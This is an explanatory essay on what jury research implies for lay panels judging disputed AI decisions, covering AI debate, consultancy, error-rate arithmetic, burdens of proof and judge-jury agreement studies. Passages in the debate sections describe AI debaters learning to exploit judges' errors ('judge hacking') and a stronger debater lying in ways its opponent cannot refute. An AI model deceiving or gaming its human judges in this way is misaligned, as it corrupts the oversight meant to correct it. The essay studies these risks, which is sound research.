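# What jury research shows about lay panels deciding disputes over AI decisions

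## Lay panels, juries and disputed AI decisions

A lay panel is a small group of people without special training in a subject who decide a dispute together. The most familiar example is the trial jury, which psychologists and legal scholars have studied for decades. A lay panel is also one way to settle a disputed AI decision, which is a decision or answer from an AI system that someone has challenged as wrong. AI safety researchers expect AI systems to give answers that nobody can easily check, and some propose a similar arrangement in which ordinary people judge those answers after hearing AI systems argue both sides.

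Suppose a hospital lets an AI system decide who receives an expensive drug. Under the hospital's rule, a patient gets the drug if her chance of benefiting is at least 10 per cent. The system refuses one patient because the drug helped only 4 per cent of 6,000 earlier patients with her disease. She objects because she has an uncommon subtype of the disease, and the drug helped 3 of the 25 earlier patients with that subtype, or 12 per cent. Five lay people hear one AI system defend the refusal and another attack it, and must decide whether the refusal stands.

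The defending AI can point out that with only 25 patients, three or more successes would occur by chance about 8 times in 100, even if the true rate were 4 per cent for everybody. The attacking AI can answer that there is a biological reason to expect this subtype to respond differently. A specialist would know whether that reason is sound, but the five people on the panel do not, and both systems explaining it to them are trying to win.

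### What a jury does

According to *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), lay jurors in common-law trials evaluate the facts and reach the verdict. They do not investigate the case themselves. Each side calls its own witnesses, including experts, and cross-examines the other side's. The trial judge decides which expert evidence the jurors may hear and instructs them on the law before they withdraw to deliberate. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, observes that this set-up encourages slow, careful thinking, but that jurors may rely on superficial cues when testimony confuses them.

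Her main example is the litigation over the weed killer Roundup, in which scientists testifying for opposing sides disagreed about whether the product had caused the plaintiffs' cancer. Some juries found for the plaintiffs and others for the manufacturer. After one plaintiff won, the judge wrote that the jury had found that Roundup more likely than not caused the man's cancer, but that the wider scientific question remained open, with credible evidence on both sides. A jury has to decide despite that uncertainty, and so does the hospital panel, because the patient cannot wait for a larger study.

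Much of what psychologists know about jurors' reasoning comes from mock juries, in which research participants read or watch a simulated trial and give verdicts, with or without deliberating. Researchers can change one fact in a case and keep the rest the same, which is impossible with court records. Hans recounts an experiment by the psychologist Mark Alicke about a speeding driver who caused an accident. In one version the driver was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and in the other to hide cocaine. Participants blamed the driver more when he was hiding cocaine, though the accident was the same. However, a mock juror's verdict doesn't put anyone's money or liberty at stake, and the simulated trial is usually much shorter than a real one. Studies of real juries involve real stakes, but many cases have no single correct verdict, as Hans notes, so researchers often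 compare the jury's decision with the one the trial judge would have reached.

In 1901 Learned Hand, an American lawyer and later a federal judge, described the basic difficulty. Courts call experts because jurors lack their knowledge, but when the experts disagree, the jurors must choose between them, which seems to require that same knowledge. Hand wrote that the expert is necessary "just because they [the jurors] are incompetent for such a task". Saks (2023) calls this the expert dilemma and extends it to trial judges, who must separate sound evidence from unsound for the jury without being scientists either. Saks considers judging by which witness seems more credible "more of an illusion than a solution".

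Hand's paradox does not always hold, because choosing between two statements can take less knowledge than producing either. Hans cites the legal scholar Richard Lempert's account of a trade secrets trial in which the chemistry appeared to mystify the jurors. All but one still leaned towards a sensible verdict, because a fair outcome did not depend on understanding the chemistry as a scientist would. The hospital panel is less able to decide well without specialist knowledge, because the right decision depends on whether the subtype responds differently.

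### How debate and consultancy work

AI researchers ran into a version of Hand's problem while working out how to train AI systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of task by what a human supervisor can do. In the first, a person can show the system the right behaviour, for instance by labelling pictures. In the second, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise success, as with a robot doing a backflip. In the third, a person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one because the flaw is too subtle to notice. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model writing code for people who cannot tell from reading it how it will run. If people reward whatever looks right to them, they may train the system to produce answers that look right but are wrong.

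The 2018 proposal was to set a second AI system to finding the flaws. In its simplest form, a debate goes like this:

1. Both AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A debate judge, meaning the person or model that decides which side is right, reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.
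5. One side's win is the other's loss, so each system does best by being the more convincing.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in the debate game. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

Their example of counting prime numbers shows why it might hold. Suppose one AI states how many primes there are below a billion, which no person could check by hand. The other AI can demand separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the judge checks that they add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of those counts must be false too, and the opponent points to it. The first AI must then split that half in the same way. After about thirty halvings, the two systems disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

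Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge limited to quick computations (polynomial time) can check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP. The same judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE by judging a perfectly played debate. PSPACE includes every problem solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. The theorem assumes flawless debaters and a judge who follows a fixed procedure without error.

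Part of the hospital dispute has the same structure. If the defending AI falsely claimed that the drug had helped only one of the 25 patients, its opponent could name another patient who improved, and the panel could check that one record. But no single record can settle how much 25 similar patients should count against 6,000 less similar ones. More generally, Irving and colleagues acknowledge that narrowing a dispute to a single consideration works perfectly when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but that it is unclear whether it gives the right outcome otherwise.

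To find out whether the opponent adds anything, researchers compare debate with a procedure they call consultancy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used it as their baseline, and later experimenters adopted it. The researchers assign one AI system an answer, which may be right or wrong. The system argues for that answer, the debate judge puts questions to it over several rounds, and then the judge decides. If the hospital let the five people question the defending AI and gave the patient no advocate, that would be consultancy. (The phrase "multi-agent debate" often means something else. As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out, it can refer to models that discuss a question and then vote among themselves to improve an answer, with no outside judge.)

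In the original design, Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose their answers, and both may choose the same one, so that no system has to lie. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead. For example, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave one debater a true statement and the other a false one. The hospital panel, like a jury, will hear assigned sides, so one side will always argue for the wrong outcome as well as it can.

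### Are people good enough as judges?

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, asked whether human judges can tell which debater is telling the truth when both debaters are skilled and know more than the judges do. They argued that only experiments on people could answer this, and that machine-learning researchers did not have the training to run those experiments well.

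They described debate as amplifying a panel's existing strengths or biases. Suppose a panel starts out trusting the larger sample but will change its mind if shown that the sample contains the wrong sort of patient. An honest advocate can correct this panel's mistake, so it judges better than it could have alone. If a panel instead distrusts computers and welcomes any argument against one, the AI attacking the refusal will do best by feeding that distrust, whether or not the refusal was right. The panel may then end up further from the truth than if it had heard no arguments.

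Irving and Askell conjectured from this that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and misleads those below it. They acknowledged that the threshold model "is only intuition". There could be a very wide range of ability between the judges whom debate helps and those it misleads. The threshold could also vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. If so, no single test could establish that a panel is competent. The same five people might be well above the threshold for a dispute about what a record contains but well below it for one about small samples.

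The threshold may depend as much on the procedure as on the person. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate at OpenAI about theoretical computer science in which a layperson sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, a mistake the honest debater never noticed. In their next attempt they let the judge ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged that debate picked the truthful side. Two informal debates prove very little, but the layperson in the first had not been outargued, and one clarifying question might have been enough to correct the misunderstanding.

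It is still unclear whether people could tell which of two opposed copies of a strong model is correct. AISI's agenda lists this among its unsolved problems, and experiments since 2019 have had mixed results. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who read a debate improved but still chose the false statement about two times in five. The 2018 paper suggested that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might do better than one judge, and Irving and Askell added that several people discussing an answer might do better still.

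### Where the comparison with juries holds and where it may fail

Irving and colleagues themselves compared AI debates to trials in their 2018 paper. In a trial, experts explain their field to people who know nothing about it, while opposing advocates contest the explanation. They proposed that knowing when this process reaches the truth would help in designing AI debates. Like a jury, the hospital panel is made up of laypeople who hear opposing advocates and give a binding verdict, which in this case determines whether the patient gets the drug.

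Debate as its inventors planned it is less like a trial on that last point, because they meant it for training. The judge's verdict is a reward that shapes the AI system, which can answer questions without debate once training is over. A jury's mistake affects the parties to one case, but if judges repeatedly make the same mistake during training, the system learns to rely on it.

Courts also give juries protections that a panel would lack unless someone built them. Before a trial, lawyers question prospective jurors about beliefs or experiences that might prevent a fair judgement. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (Naik, 2026) describes this process, called voir dire, as the main safeguard of the right to a fair hearing. During the trial, witnesses testify under oath and the judge can keep unsound expert evidence from the jury. The hospital panel has no trial judge,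 so it hears whatever the two AI systems present, and the only check on a misleading claim is the opposing system's reply. Irving and colleagues warn that this check fails if one debater is much stronger, because it can then lie in ways the other cannot refute. A panel could have an advantage over a jury here, because the hospital can run the same model on both sides, while a court cannot give two litigants equally skilled lawyers.

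Evenly matched advocates may still both be far more capable than any lawyer, and this is probably where courtroom evidence is least reliable. A trial lawyer argues before a limited number of juries in a career and gets little feedback on what swayed them, while an AI system can train on thousands of verdicts. It may learn what is true and how to explain it, or it may learn to exploit judges' errors, which researchers call judge hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) study training in which an AI model does the judging. They expect debate training to lead to judge hacking by default unless designers restrict what the debaters can do. They also caution that their set-up, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, differs in important ways from people supervising an AI system that surpasses them. Any conclusion about how human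 panels would fare against such advocates is therefore an inference.

The last difference is volume. A court can spend days or weeks on one dispute. Irving and Askell asked the judges of their informal debates to spend no more than 15 to 20 minutes on each, and thought that aligning a very capable system might take thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions of short judgements or more. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list limited attention and throughput among the five main bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. To address the shortage, the 2018 paper proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. A hospital that refused treatment to thousands of patients a year might want to do the same, and most patients who objected would then get a model's prediction of what five people would have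 decided.

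## What it takes to overturn decisions reliably

Suppose the hospital's panel decides 70 per cent of its disputes correctly. That alone does not tell the hospital whether to give the panel power over the AI system. The panel can leave a wrong refusal in place or reverse a right one, and how many mistakes of each kind it makes depends on how often the system was right to begin with. Three quantities are needed:

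- *s* is the share of wrong AI decisions that the panel overturns (correct overturns).
- *f* is the share of right AI decisions that the panel overturns (wrongful overturns).
- *e* is the share of disputed decisions that are wrong.

A perfect panel would have an *s* of 1 and an *f* of 0, while a panel that tossed a coin would have 0.5 for both. Take a yes-or-no decision, so that overturning a wrong answer always produces the right one. As a share of all disputes, the panel removes *e* × *s* errors and creates (1 − *e*) × *f* new ones. It reduces the total only if it removes more than it creates, which rearranges to:

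*s*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

The right-hand side is the odds that a disputed decision was right. The left-hand side is how many times more likely the panel is to overturn a wrong decision than a right one, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio. *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) shows that many legal rules amount to requiring the likelihood ratio of the evidence to exceed some threshold.

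Now suppose the panel hears 1,000 disputes and is right 70 per cent of the time, whether the AI was right or wrong. Then *s* is 0.7, *f* is 0.3 and their ratio is about 2.3. If 5 per cent of the AI's decisions are wrong, the panel corrects 35 of the 50 errors but overturns 285 of the 950 right decisions, so errors rise from 50 to 300. If 40 per cent are wrong, the panel corrects 280 of the 400 errors and overturns 180 of the 600 right decisions, so errors fall from 400 to 300. The panel leaves 300 errors however many the AI made, so it helps only when more than 30 per cent of the disputed decisions are wrong.

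Even a much better panel can fail this test. According to *Do Juries Meet Our Expectations?* (2002), surveys show that for serious crimes most people want juries to convict fewer than 10 per cent of the innocent and acquit fewer than 10 per cent of the guilty. A panel that barely met that standard would have a ratio of about 9, and would still add more errors than it corrected if fewer than one in ten disputed decisions were wrong.

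When researchers know the right answers, they can measure how often people reject wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people who were not car professionals whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, and showed them advice from an AI system that was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants rejected about 39 per cent of the wrong advice and 28 per cent of the right advice. The first rate was 1.4 times the second, but it needed to be 3 times the second to match the AI's accuracy, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Per 1,000 judgements, participants would have turned the AI's 250 errors into about 361. They judged alone, without advocates or discussion, so a panel's rates could be quite different.

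### Which disputes reach the panel

Those participants reviewed every piece of advice. A hospital panel would see only the refusals that somebody challenged, which could help it a great deal. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that appeals let society use what litigants know about mistakes in their own cases. If the losers of wrong decisions are more likely to appeal, a higher tribunal can correct errors cheaply by hearing only some cases. Suppose the hospital's AI is wrong about 5 per cent of the patients it refuses. If those patients are ten times as likely to object as the rest, about 34 per cent of the disputed refusals will be wrong, and a panel that is right 70 per cent of the time will do slightly more good than harm.

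This depends on patients having some idea whether the refusal was wrong and having something to lose by objecting. A patient who loses nothing by objecting may as well do it. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about the termination of disability benefits, the U.S. Supreme Court similarly reasoned that most recipients would ask for a hearing if their payments continued until it was held. A hospital that put no burden on objecting might therefore fill its panel's docket with correct refusals. If it made objecting difficult, some wrongly refused patients would give up, and the panel couldn't correct those decisions. The panel also won't see many wrong approvals, since a patient who gets the drug has no reason to complain.

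The same case shows that reversal rates can mislead. The parties cited figures for the benefits system ranging from 58.6 per cent of appealed reconsideration decisions to 3.3 per cent overall, depending on what they counted. Even the higher figure did not measure how often the original officials were wrong on the evidence before them, because recipients could submit new evidence on appeal.

The hospital could also send the panel the disputes in which the AI had low confidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people 122 test items on which a model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them (62 per cent). If these had been yes-or-no decisions, even a coin toss would have reduced the errors. But people who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not. A panel that receives the right cases may therefore still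 miss errors by deferring too much to the AI.

Shavell (2010) adds that an appeal isn't worth hearing when reversal is so unlikely that the expected benefit is less than the cost. A lay panel has even more reason to screen out weak disputes, because hearing them takes time and each one gives the panel another chance to overturn a correct decision.

For the same reason, improving the AI makes it harder for a panel to correct more errors than it introduces. If 10 per cent of disputed decisions are wrong, the panel must overturn wrong decisions at more than 9 times the rate it overturns right ones. If 1 per cent are wrong, it needs a ratio above 99, so a panel that caught 70 per cent of the errors could overturn only about 7 in every 1,000 right decisions before it did more harm than good. In an experiment on detecting lies, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025),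 people who saw predictions from a model that was 90 per cent accurate reached only 76 per cent themselves, so they would have done better by following the model every time. With a much weaker model, people scored 57 per cent and did not significantly improve on it either, so people may not find an AI's mistakes even when it makes many. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that organisations adopt AI to overcome human imperfections and then appoint the same imperfect humans to oversee it.

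### When one error is worse than the other

So far every error has counted the same. Kaplow's more general rule multiplies the threshold by the harm of wrongly intervening divided by the benefit of rightly intervening. For the hospital, this ratio is the harm of giving the drug to a patient who should not have it, divided by the benefit of giving it to one who should.

Suppose that refusing a patient who qualifies is 20 times as bad as treating one who doesn't. With 5 per cent of refusals wrong, the required ratio falls from 19 to 0.95, which the 70 per cent panel easily meets. The panel still raises the number of errors from 50 to 300, but the harm, counted in units of one needless treatment, falls from 1,000 to 585 because only 15 wrongful refusals remain. The harm totals change if the drug is scarce and each needless treatment deprives another patient of it.

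The risks are reversed in breast screening, where reviewers mostly overturn decisions to investigate further. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used an AI tool in place of one of the two professionals who normally read each mammogram, on past cases from two British screening centres. Pairs of professional readers then arbitrated. They overruled the tool on 2,307 of its 3,124 recalls of women without cancer, an *s* of about 74 per cent. They also overruled 93 recalls of women who had cancer or whose cancer was found later.

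That is about 25 needless recalls avoided for each correct recall lost, which is an excellent result if all errors count equally. Someone who thought a lost chance of finding cancer was more than 25 times as bad as a needless recall would call it a bad result. But the 93 cases may overstate the harm. Only 13 were cancers that the original screening had detected, and in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had marked the wrong place. The readers were also trained specialists, so their success is weak evidence of what laypeople could do with the same images.

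### Burdens of proof and deference

A court worried about wrongful overturns can tell the panel to require stronger evidence. Signal detection theory is the usual way to model this, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people monitoring AI systems. Evidence against wrong decisions tends to be stronger than evidence against right ones, but the two ranges overlap. The panel overturns a decision whenever the evidence against it passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces *f*, but it also reduces *s*, because some wrong decisions have only moderately strong evidence against them.

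The table applies this model to the 70 per cent panel, assuming that the strength of evidence follows two bell curves of equal width. The panel is equally good at telling right decisions from wrong ones in every row, and only its threshold changes.

| Evidence the panel requires | *s* | *f* | Errors left if 50 of 1,000 decisions were wrong | Errors left if 400 of 1,000 were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
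| Even-handed | 70% | 30% | 300 | 300 |
| Strong | 28% | 5% | 84 | 320 |
| Very strong | 10% | 1% | 54 | 366 |

When few decisions are wrong, a stricter threshold prevents most of the damage, but the panel still does no good. To break even, it could overturn no more than about one right decision in 1,000, and it would then catch only about 2 per cent of the wrong ones, so the hospital might as well not have a panel. When 40 per cent of decisions are wrong, the same strictness leaves more errors than the even-handed rule did.

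Lawyers usually express a burden of proof as a probability. Under the preponderance standard, the usual one in civil cases, a claim must be more likely true than not. For illustration, Kaplow takes "clear and convincing" evidence to mean a probability above 75 per cent, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to mean one above 90 or 95 per cent. If 5 per cent of disputed refusals are wrong, the preponderance standard requires evidence more than 19 times as likely to arise when the refusal is wrong as when it is right. The 75 per cent threshold multiplies that required ratio by 3, and the 90 and 95 per cent thresholds multiply it by 9 and 19. A panel that began by assuming the refusal was as likely to be wrong as right would overturn it on far weaker evidence, while believing it had applied the standard correctly.

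A burden of proof can't by itself guarantee a particular balance of errors. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) shows that the same threshold can produce any ratio of false acquittals to false convictions, depending on how well juries tell guilty defendants from innocent ones and how many defendants are guilty. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. Many lawyers have wrongly inferred from this that jurors should convict only if they are at least 91 per cent certain.

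Deference to the first decision works like a burden of proof on whoever challenges it. An appeal court considers the question afresh under de novo review, but under the "substantial evidence" standard it must accept many findings it might have decided differently. The US Supreme Court applied that standard to asylum cases in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* in March 2026. Quarles' *Supreme Court Clarifies Standard of Review for Asylum Persecution Determinations* (2026) explains that a court may now overturn the immigration agency's finding on persecution only if any reasonable adjudicator would be compelled to disagree. Valdez's *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens' Access* (2026) reports that before the ruling, six federal circuits had reviewed such findings de novo and five had deferred.

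How much these formulas change what judges do is less clear. Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *How Important Are Standards of Review* found that appeals decided de novo were nearly 20 per cent more likely to end in reversal than those under deferential standards, but it also mentions studies in Texas and California in which changing the standard often made no difference. Peters examined 241 California appeals and found that courts reversed between 15 and nearly 40 per cent of decisions, depending on how they defined "abuse of discretion", another deferential standard. Peters acknowledges that the judges may have picked the definition to fit the result.

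*Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) provides better evidence that thresholds can move. Starting in 2002, a surge in immigration appeals raised the caseload of two federal circuits by more than 40 per cent. Those circuits began to reverse trial courts less often in unrelated civil cases, although the formal standards had not changed. We can't tell from Huang's data whether the missing reversals would have been right. But if overloaded professional judges become more deferential without announcing it, a hospital panel with a long queue may well do the same, and its *s* would fall even though nobody had changed its instructions.

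### Reasons to keep a panel that adds errors

One might object that counting errors leaves out much of what makes a panel valuable. Saks, in *Enhancing and Restraining Accuracy in Adjudication*, observes that psychologists who advise courts tend to assume that the law's only aim is more correct decisions. Hedden, in *Should Juries Deliberate?*, mentions other things people value in juries, including that they give the decision to ordinary citizens instead of a judge who represents the state. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) links human oversight of AI to dignity, legitimacy and accountability, and says that people trust a system more if they know a human is involved.

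These are good reasons to hear the patient out and explain the refusal to her, whatever the dispute is about, but weaker reasons to let five laypeople reverse a medical judgement. The hospital could give her a hearing before an impartial person, with written reasons, and refer any serious doubt to a specialist. If most of a panel's reversals were mistakes, as they would be in the 5 per cent example, the trust it inspires would be an odd defence of it. Other patients also have a stake. The Supreme Court warned in *Mathews* that the cost of protecting people who probably don't qualify may come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

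Deterrence is a more serious defence, because a panel that adds errors might still make the hospital more careful later. It applies to disputes in which the operator can improve its system and is worse off when its decisions are reversed. It also requires the panel to overturn wrong decisions clearly more often than right ones, since otherwise the hospital gains little by getting decisions right. Kaplow (2011), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that the best threshold in such settings balances deterring harmful conduct against discouraging good conduct. For example, a hospital that often lost disputes over correct refusals might stop refusing people.

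The objection succeeds most clearly where a dispute has no factual answer. A panel can be wrong about whether the patient's subtype responds differently to the drug, because that is a factual question even if nobody yet knows the answer. But whether a 10 per cent chance of benefit should be enough to receive an expensive drug is a question of value. No later study could show that the panel was wrong to overturn that rule, so *s* and *f* have no meaning for such decisions, and it is not obvious that specialists would make them better than other citizens.

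Many real disputes mix the two. The hospital could ask specialists how likely the drug is to work and ask laypeople what chance is worth paying for. Laypeople could also decide how many needless treatments are worth accepting to avoid one wrongful refusal, which is the cost ratio in Kaplow's rule. They would have to decide this before any patient objected. In a 1982 case that DeKay quotes, the Supreme Court held that a standard of proof must be set in advance for a whole class of cases, so that both sides know how the risk of error will be divided between them.

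## How accurate jury verdicts are

Measuring *s* and *f* for a real panel requires knowing which of the decisions before it were wrong, and in jury trials hardly anybody knows the correct verdict. DNA testing has occasionally proved that a jury convicted the wrong person, but Spencer (2006) points out in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* that such cases are too unusual to support conclusions about ordinary verdicts.

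It is also unclear what a correct verdict is. In one sense, a jury is correct if it properly applies the legal standard to the evidence it heard, so it can correctly acquit a guilty man if the prosecution failed to prove his guilt. In the other, it is correct if it agrees with an impartial observer who has complete information. Spencer's estimates allow for either. The hospital needs the second kind of correctness, because a patient who would have benefited from the drug is worse off without it, however carefully the panel weighed the arguments.

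Since nobody has the complete information, researchers most often fall back on the opinion of the judge who sat through the same trial.

### Agreement with the trial judge

For *The American Jury* (1966), Kalven and Zeisel collected questionnaires from 555 judges about 3,576 American criminal trials of the 1950s. Each judge reported the jury's verdict and the verdict he or she would have given without a jury. The two verdicts matched in 78 per cent of trials. (Kalven and Zeisel split hung juries, which could not reach a verdict, evenly between acquittals and convictions.) In 19 per cent of trials the judge would have convicted a defendant whom the jury acquitted, and the reverse happened in only 3 per cent. According to *Decisionmaking About General Damages*, they also found 79 per cent agreement in personal injury trials, where juries were no more inclined than judges to favour the plaintiff.

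Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, partly repeated the study with felony trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington and Maricopa County, Arizona. Court staff asked the judges for their own verdicts before the juries returned. Judge and jury agreed in 75 per cent of the 318 trials with data from both, and judges were again more willing to convict. Agreement ranged from 64 per cent in Washington and 66 in the Bronx to 88 in Los Angeles and 89 in Maricopa County. Eisenberg and colleagues caution that plea bargaining may send a different mix of cases to trial in each place, so the differences need not mean that some juries were worse than others.

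Judges and juries seem to disagree more because they set different thresholds for conviction than because they understand the evidence differently. Judges and jurors rated how strongly the evidence favoured the prosecution, from 1 to 7. In cases the judge rated 4, the middle of the scale, judges would have convicted about 65 per cent of the time and juries convicted about half the time. In cases the judge rated 5, judges would have convicted over 90 per cent of the time and juries convicted nearly 80 per cent of the time. Juries responded to the evidence much as judges did, but they seemed to apply a stricter burden of proof.

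If jurors often went wrong because they could not follow the evidence, they should disagree with the judge more often in complex trials. Kalven and Zeisel found no such pattern, and Hans reports that Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod did not find one either in a 1994 field study. Eisenberg and colleagues asked judges and jurors to rate each trial's complexity and found these rates of agreement:

| Rated complexity | Evidence, rated by the judge | Evidence, rated by the jury | Law, rated by the judge |
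|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 131 of 172 (76%) | 38 of 45 (84%) | 116 of 149 (78%) |
| Medium | 84 of 104 (81%) | 161 of 214 (75%) | 85 of 111 (77%) |
| High | 7 of 13 (54%) | 13 of 16 (81%) | 21 of 29 (72%) |

The only sign of a problem is in the 13 trials whose evidence the judge considered highly complex. With so few trials, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 25 to 81 per cent, so the results neither show that complexity causes disagreement nor rule it out. A dispute like the hospital's, which depends on a small sample and a contested biological mechanism, probably belongs in that bottom row, where the study provides the least evidence.

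### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement between judge and jury is less convincing evidence of accuracy when a case turns on science, because most judges are laypeople in science too. Hans cites a study in which only 7.35 per cent of federal judges had majored in science and technology fields, and other research in which judges relied on many of the same mental shortcuts as people without legal training. Judge and jury also hear the same witnesses, so if a persuasive expert misleads them both, researchers will count the trial as an agreement.

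Judges and juries also agree partly by chance, because both convict most defendants. Excluding hung juries, Spencer puts agreement at 80 per cent in the 1950s trials and 77 per cent in the later ones. A judge and jury who convicted at the observed rates but ignored the evidence would still have agreed 62 per cent of the time.

Spencer's method extracts an estimate of accuracy from these figures without assuming that the judge is right. Suppose the judge and the jury each reach the correct verdict with probability *p*, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is:

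*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

An agreement rate of 77 per cent gives a *p* of about 87 per cent: both are right in about 75 per cent of trials and both are wrong in about 2 per cent. The older trials give 89 per cent. (The equation has a second solution, in which judge and jury are each *wrong* 87 per cent of the time. Agreement rates alone cannot exclude it, so Spencer simply takes the favourable one.)

Both assumptions probably make juries look more accurate than they are. If judges are 10 percentage points more accurate than juries, the estimate for the later trials falls from 87 to 82 per cent. If judge and jury tend to make the same mistakes, or to struggle with the same cases, they will agree more often than independent deciders would. If this added 11.5 points to the agreement rate, the jury's accuracy would be 78 per cent. Spencer therefore treats 87 and 89 per cent as upper limits, provided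 that judges are on average at least as accurate as juries and that neither is less likely to err when the other does.

The same reasoning weakens the finding about complex trials. If judge and jury were both right in 75 per cent of simple trials and both wrong in 2 per cent, and both right in 60 per cent of complex trials and both wrong in 17 per cent, they would agree in 77 per cent of each group. But if the jury were right in half of the disagreements, its accuracy would fall from about 87 per cent in simple trials to about 72 per cent in complex ones. Steady agreement is good evidence that complexity doesn't confuse juries much more than it confuses judges, but it doesn't show how much complexity confuses both.

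### What the estimates would mean for a panel

To separate wrongful convictions from wrongful acquittals, Spencer fitted a statistical model to the later trials. The model used the ratings of evidence strength and treated the correct verdict as a hidden variable. In the simpler of the two versions that fitted well, about 28 per cent of defendants were not guilty. Juries convicted 25 per cent of those defendants and acquitted 14 per cent of the guilty ones. Judges would have convicted 37 per cent of the not guilty and acquitted 2 per cent of the guilty. Overall, judges were slightly more accurate than juries, at 88 per cent against 83, but the difference is no larger than its standard error.

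If we treat the prosecution's charge as the disputed decision and an acquittal as an overturn, these rates give the juries an *s* of 75 per cent and an *f* of 14 per cent, a ratio of about 5.4. If the courts had convicted everybody, 280 of every 1,000 verdicts would have been wrong. With juries, about 171 were wrong, so the juries did much more good than harm.

A hospital panel with the same two rates would reduce errors only if more than about 16 per cent of the disputed refusals were wrong. If 5 per cent were wrong, it would correct about 38 of the 50 errors in 1,000 disputes but overturn 133 correct refusals. The hospital could tell the panel to require stronger evidence before overturning a refusal. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, a panel as discerning as these juries that overturned only 1 per cent of correct refusals would catch about 28 per cent of the wrong ones, and errors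 would fall from 50 to about 45. That is better than the 70 per cent panel could do at any threshold, but it would take 1,000 hearings to remove only about five errors.

This calculation is uncertain, and it applies results from criminal trials to a quite different kind of dispute. The standard error on the 25 per cent figure is 7 percentage points, before allowing for possible error in the model itself. The model assumes that judge and jury err independently, given the true state of the case and their ratings of the evidence, which is false when strong evidence misleads both. It may also have sorted some cases by whether the proof was sufficient rather than whether the defendant committed the crime. Spencer warns against applying the results even to other trials, and panels that judge AI systems differ more from the trials in the study.

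### What jurors do with difficult evidence

These figures can't show whether jurors weighed an expert's reasoning or just trusted the more impressive witness. Shari Seidman Diamond and colleagues had an unusual opportunity to find out because they could study the videotaped deliberations of fifty real civil juries in Arizona. The state also lets jurors submit written questions to witnesses, so the researchers had a record of what jurors wanted to know as they heard the evidence.

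Jurors in the fifty trials asked experts 257 questions. Only 5.8 per cent were about credentials or experience. A third were about causation, and others were about the basis for the expert's conclusions. During deliberations, jurors discussed credentials but also tried to work out whether the experts' testimony was accurate. Jurors who had mastered the evidence helped the others and tended to be the most influential.

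Diamond concluded that jurors were engaging with the substance of the testimony, and the recordings are better evidence of this than any verdict could be. They are weaker evidence that the jurors understood it correctly, because a juror can ask a sensible question about causation and misunderstand the answer. Jurors may also have little need to ask about credentials, since lawyers usually go through an expert's qualifications before the testimony begins.

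Lempert reviewed thirteen jury trials that were complex because of their length or subject matter, including antitrust suits and disputes about asbestos, polluted groundwater and junk bonds. He rated eleven of the verdicts as highly or moderately defensible and two as low in defensibility. He concluded that jurors who did not follow all of the technical evidence could usually understand enough of it to decide rationally.

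Eleven out of thirteen is close to Spencer's upper limits, but the figures measure different things. Lempert called a verdict defensible if it was close to what a judge would have decided or if it seemed fair and reasonable, and a defensible verdict can still be wrong. He could use only trials that scholars or journalists had already investigated seriously, and they may have chosen those trials because something remarkable happened in them.

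He blamed the weaker verdicts more on the lawyers and judges than on the jurors, which makes his explanation more useful to anyone designing a panel. In the asbestos trial, several plaintiffs had asbestosis, a lung disease, in varying degrees. Their expert testified that the disease was progressive. The defence called no witness to explain that its course varies, so the jury compensated every plaintiff as though each would become as ill as the worst affected. In the groundwater trial, the jurors asked the judge what a question on the verdict form meant and received a confusing answer. They guessed wrongly and gave inconsistent answers, and the verdict was set aside.

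The hospital panel could fail in the same way as the asbestos jury, because it also depends on the opposing side to correct misleading claims. If the AI challenging the hospital's refusal overstated how differently the subtype responds and the defending AI did not correct the claim, five attentive people could reason well from a false premise.

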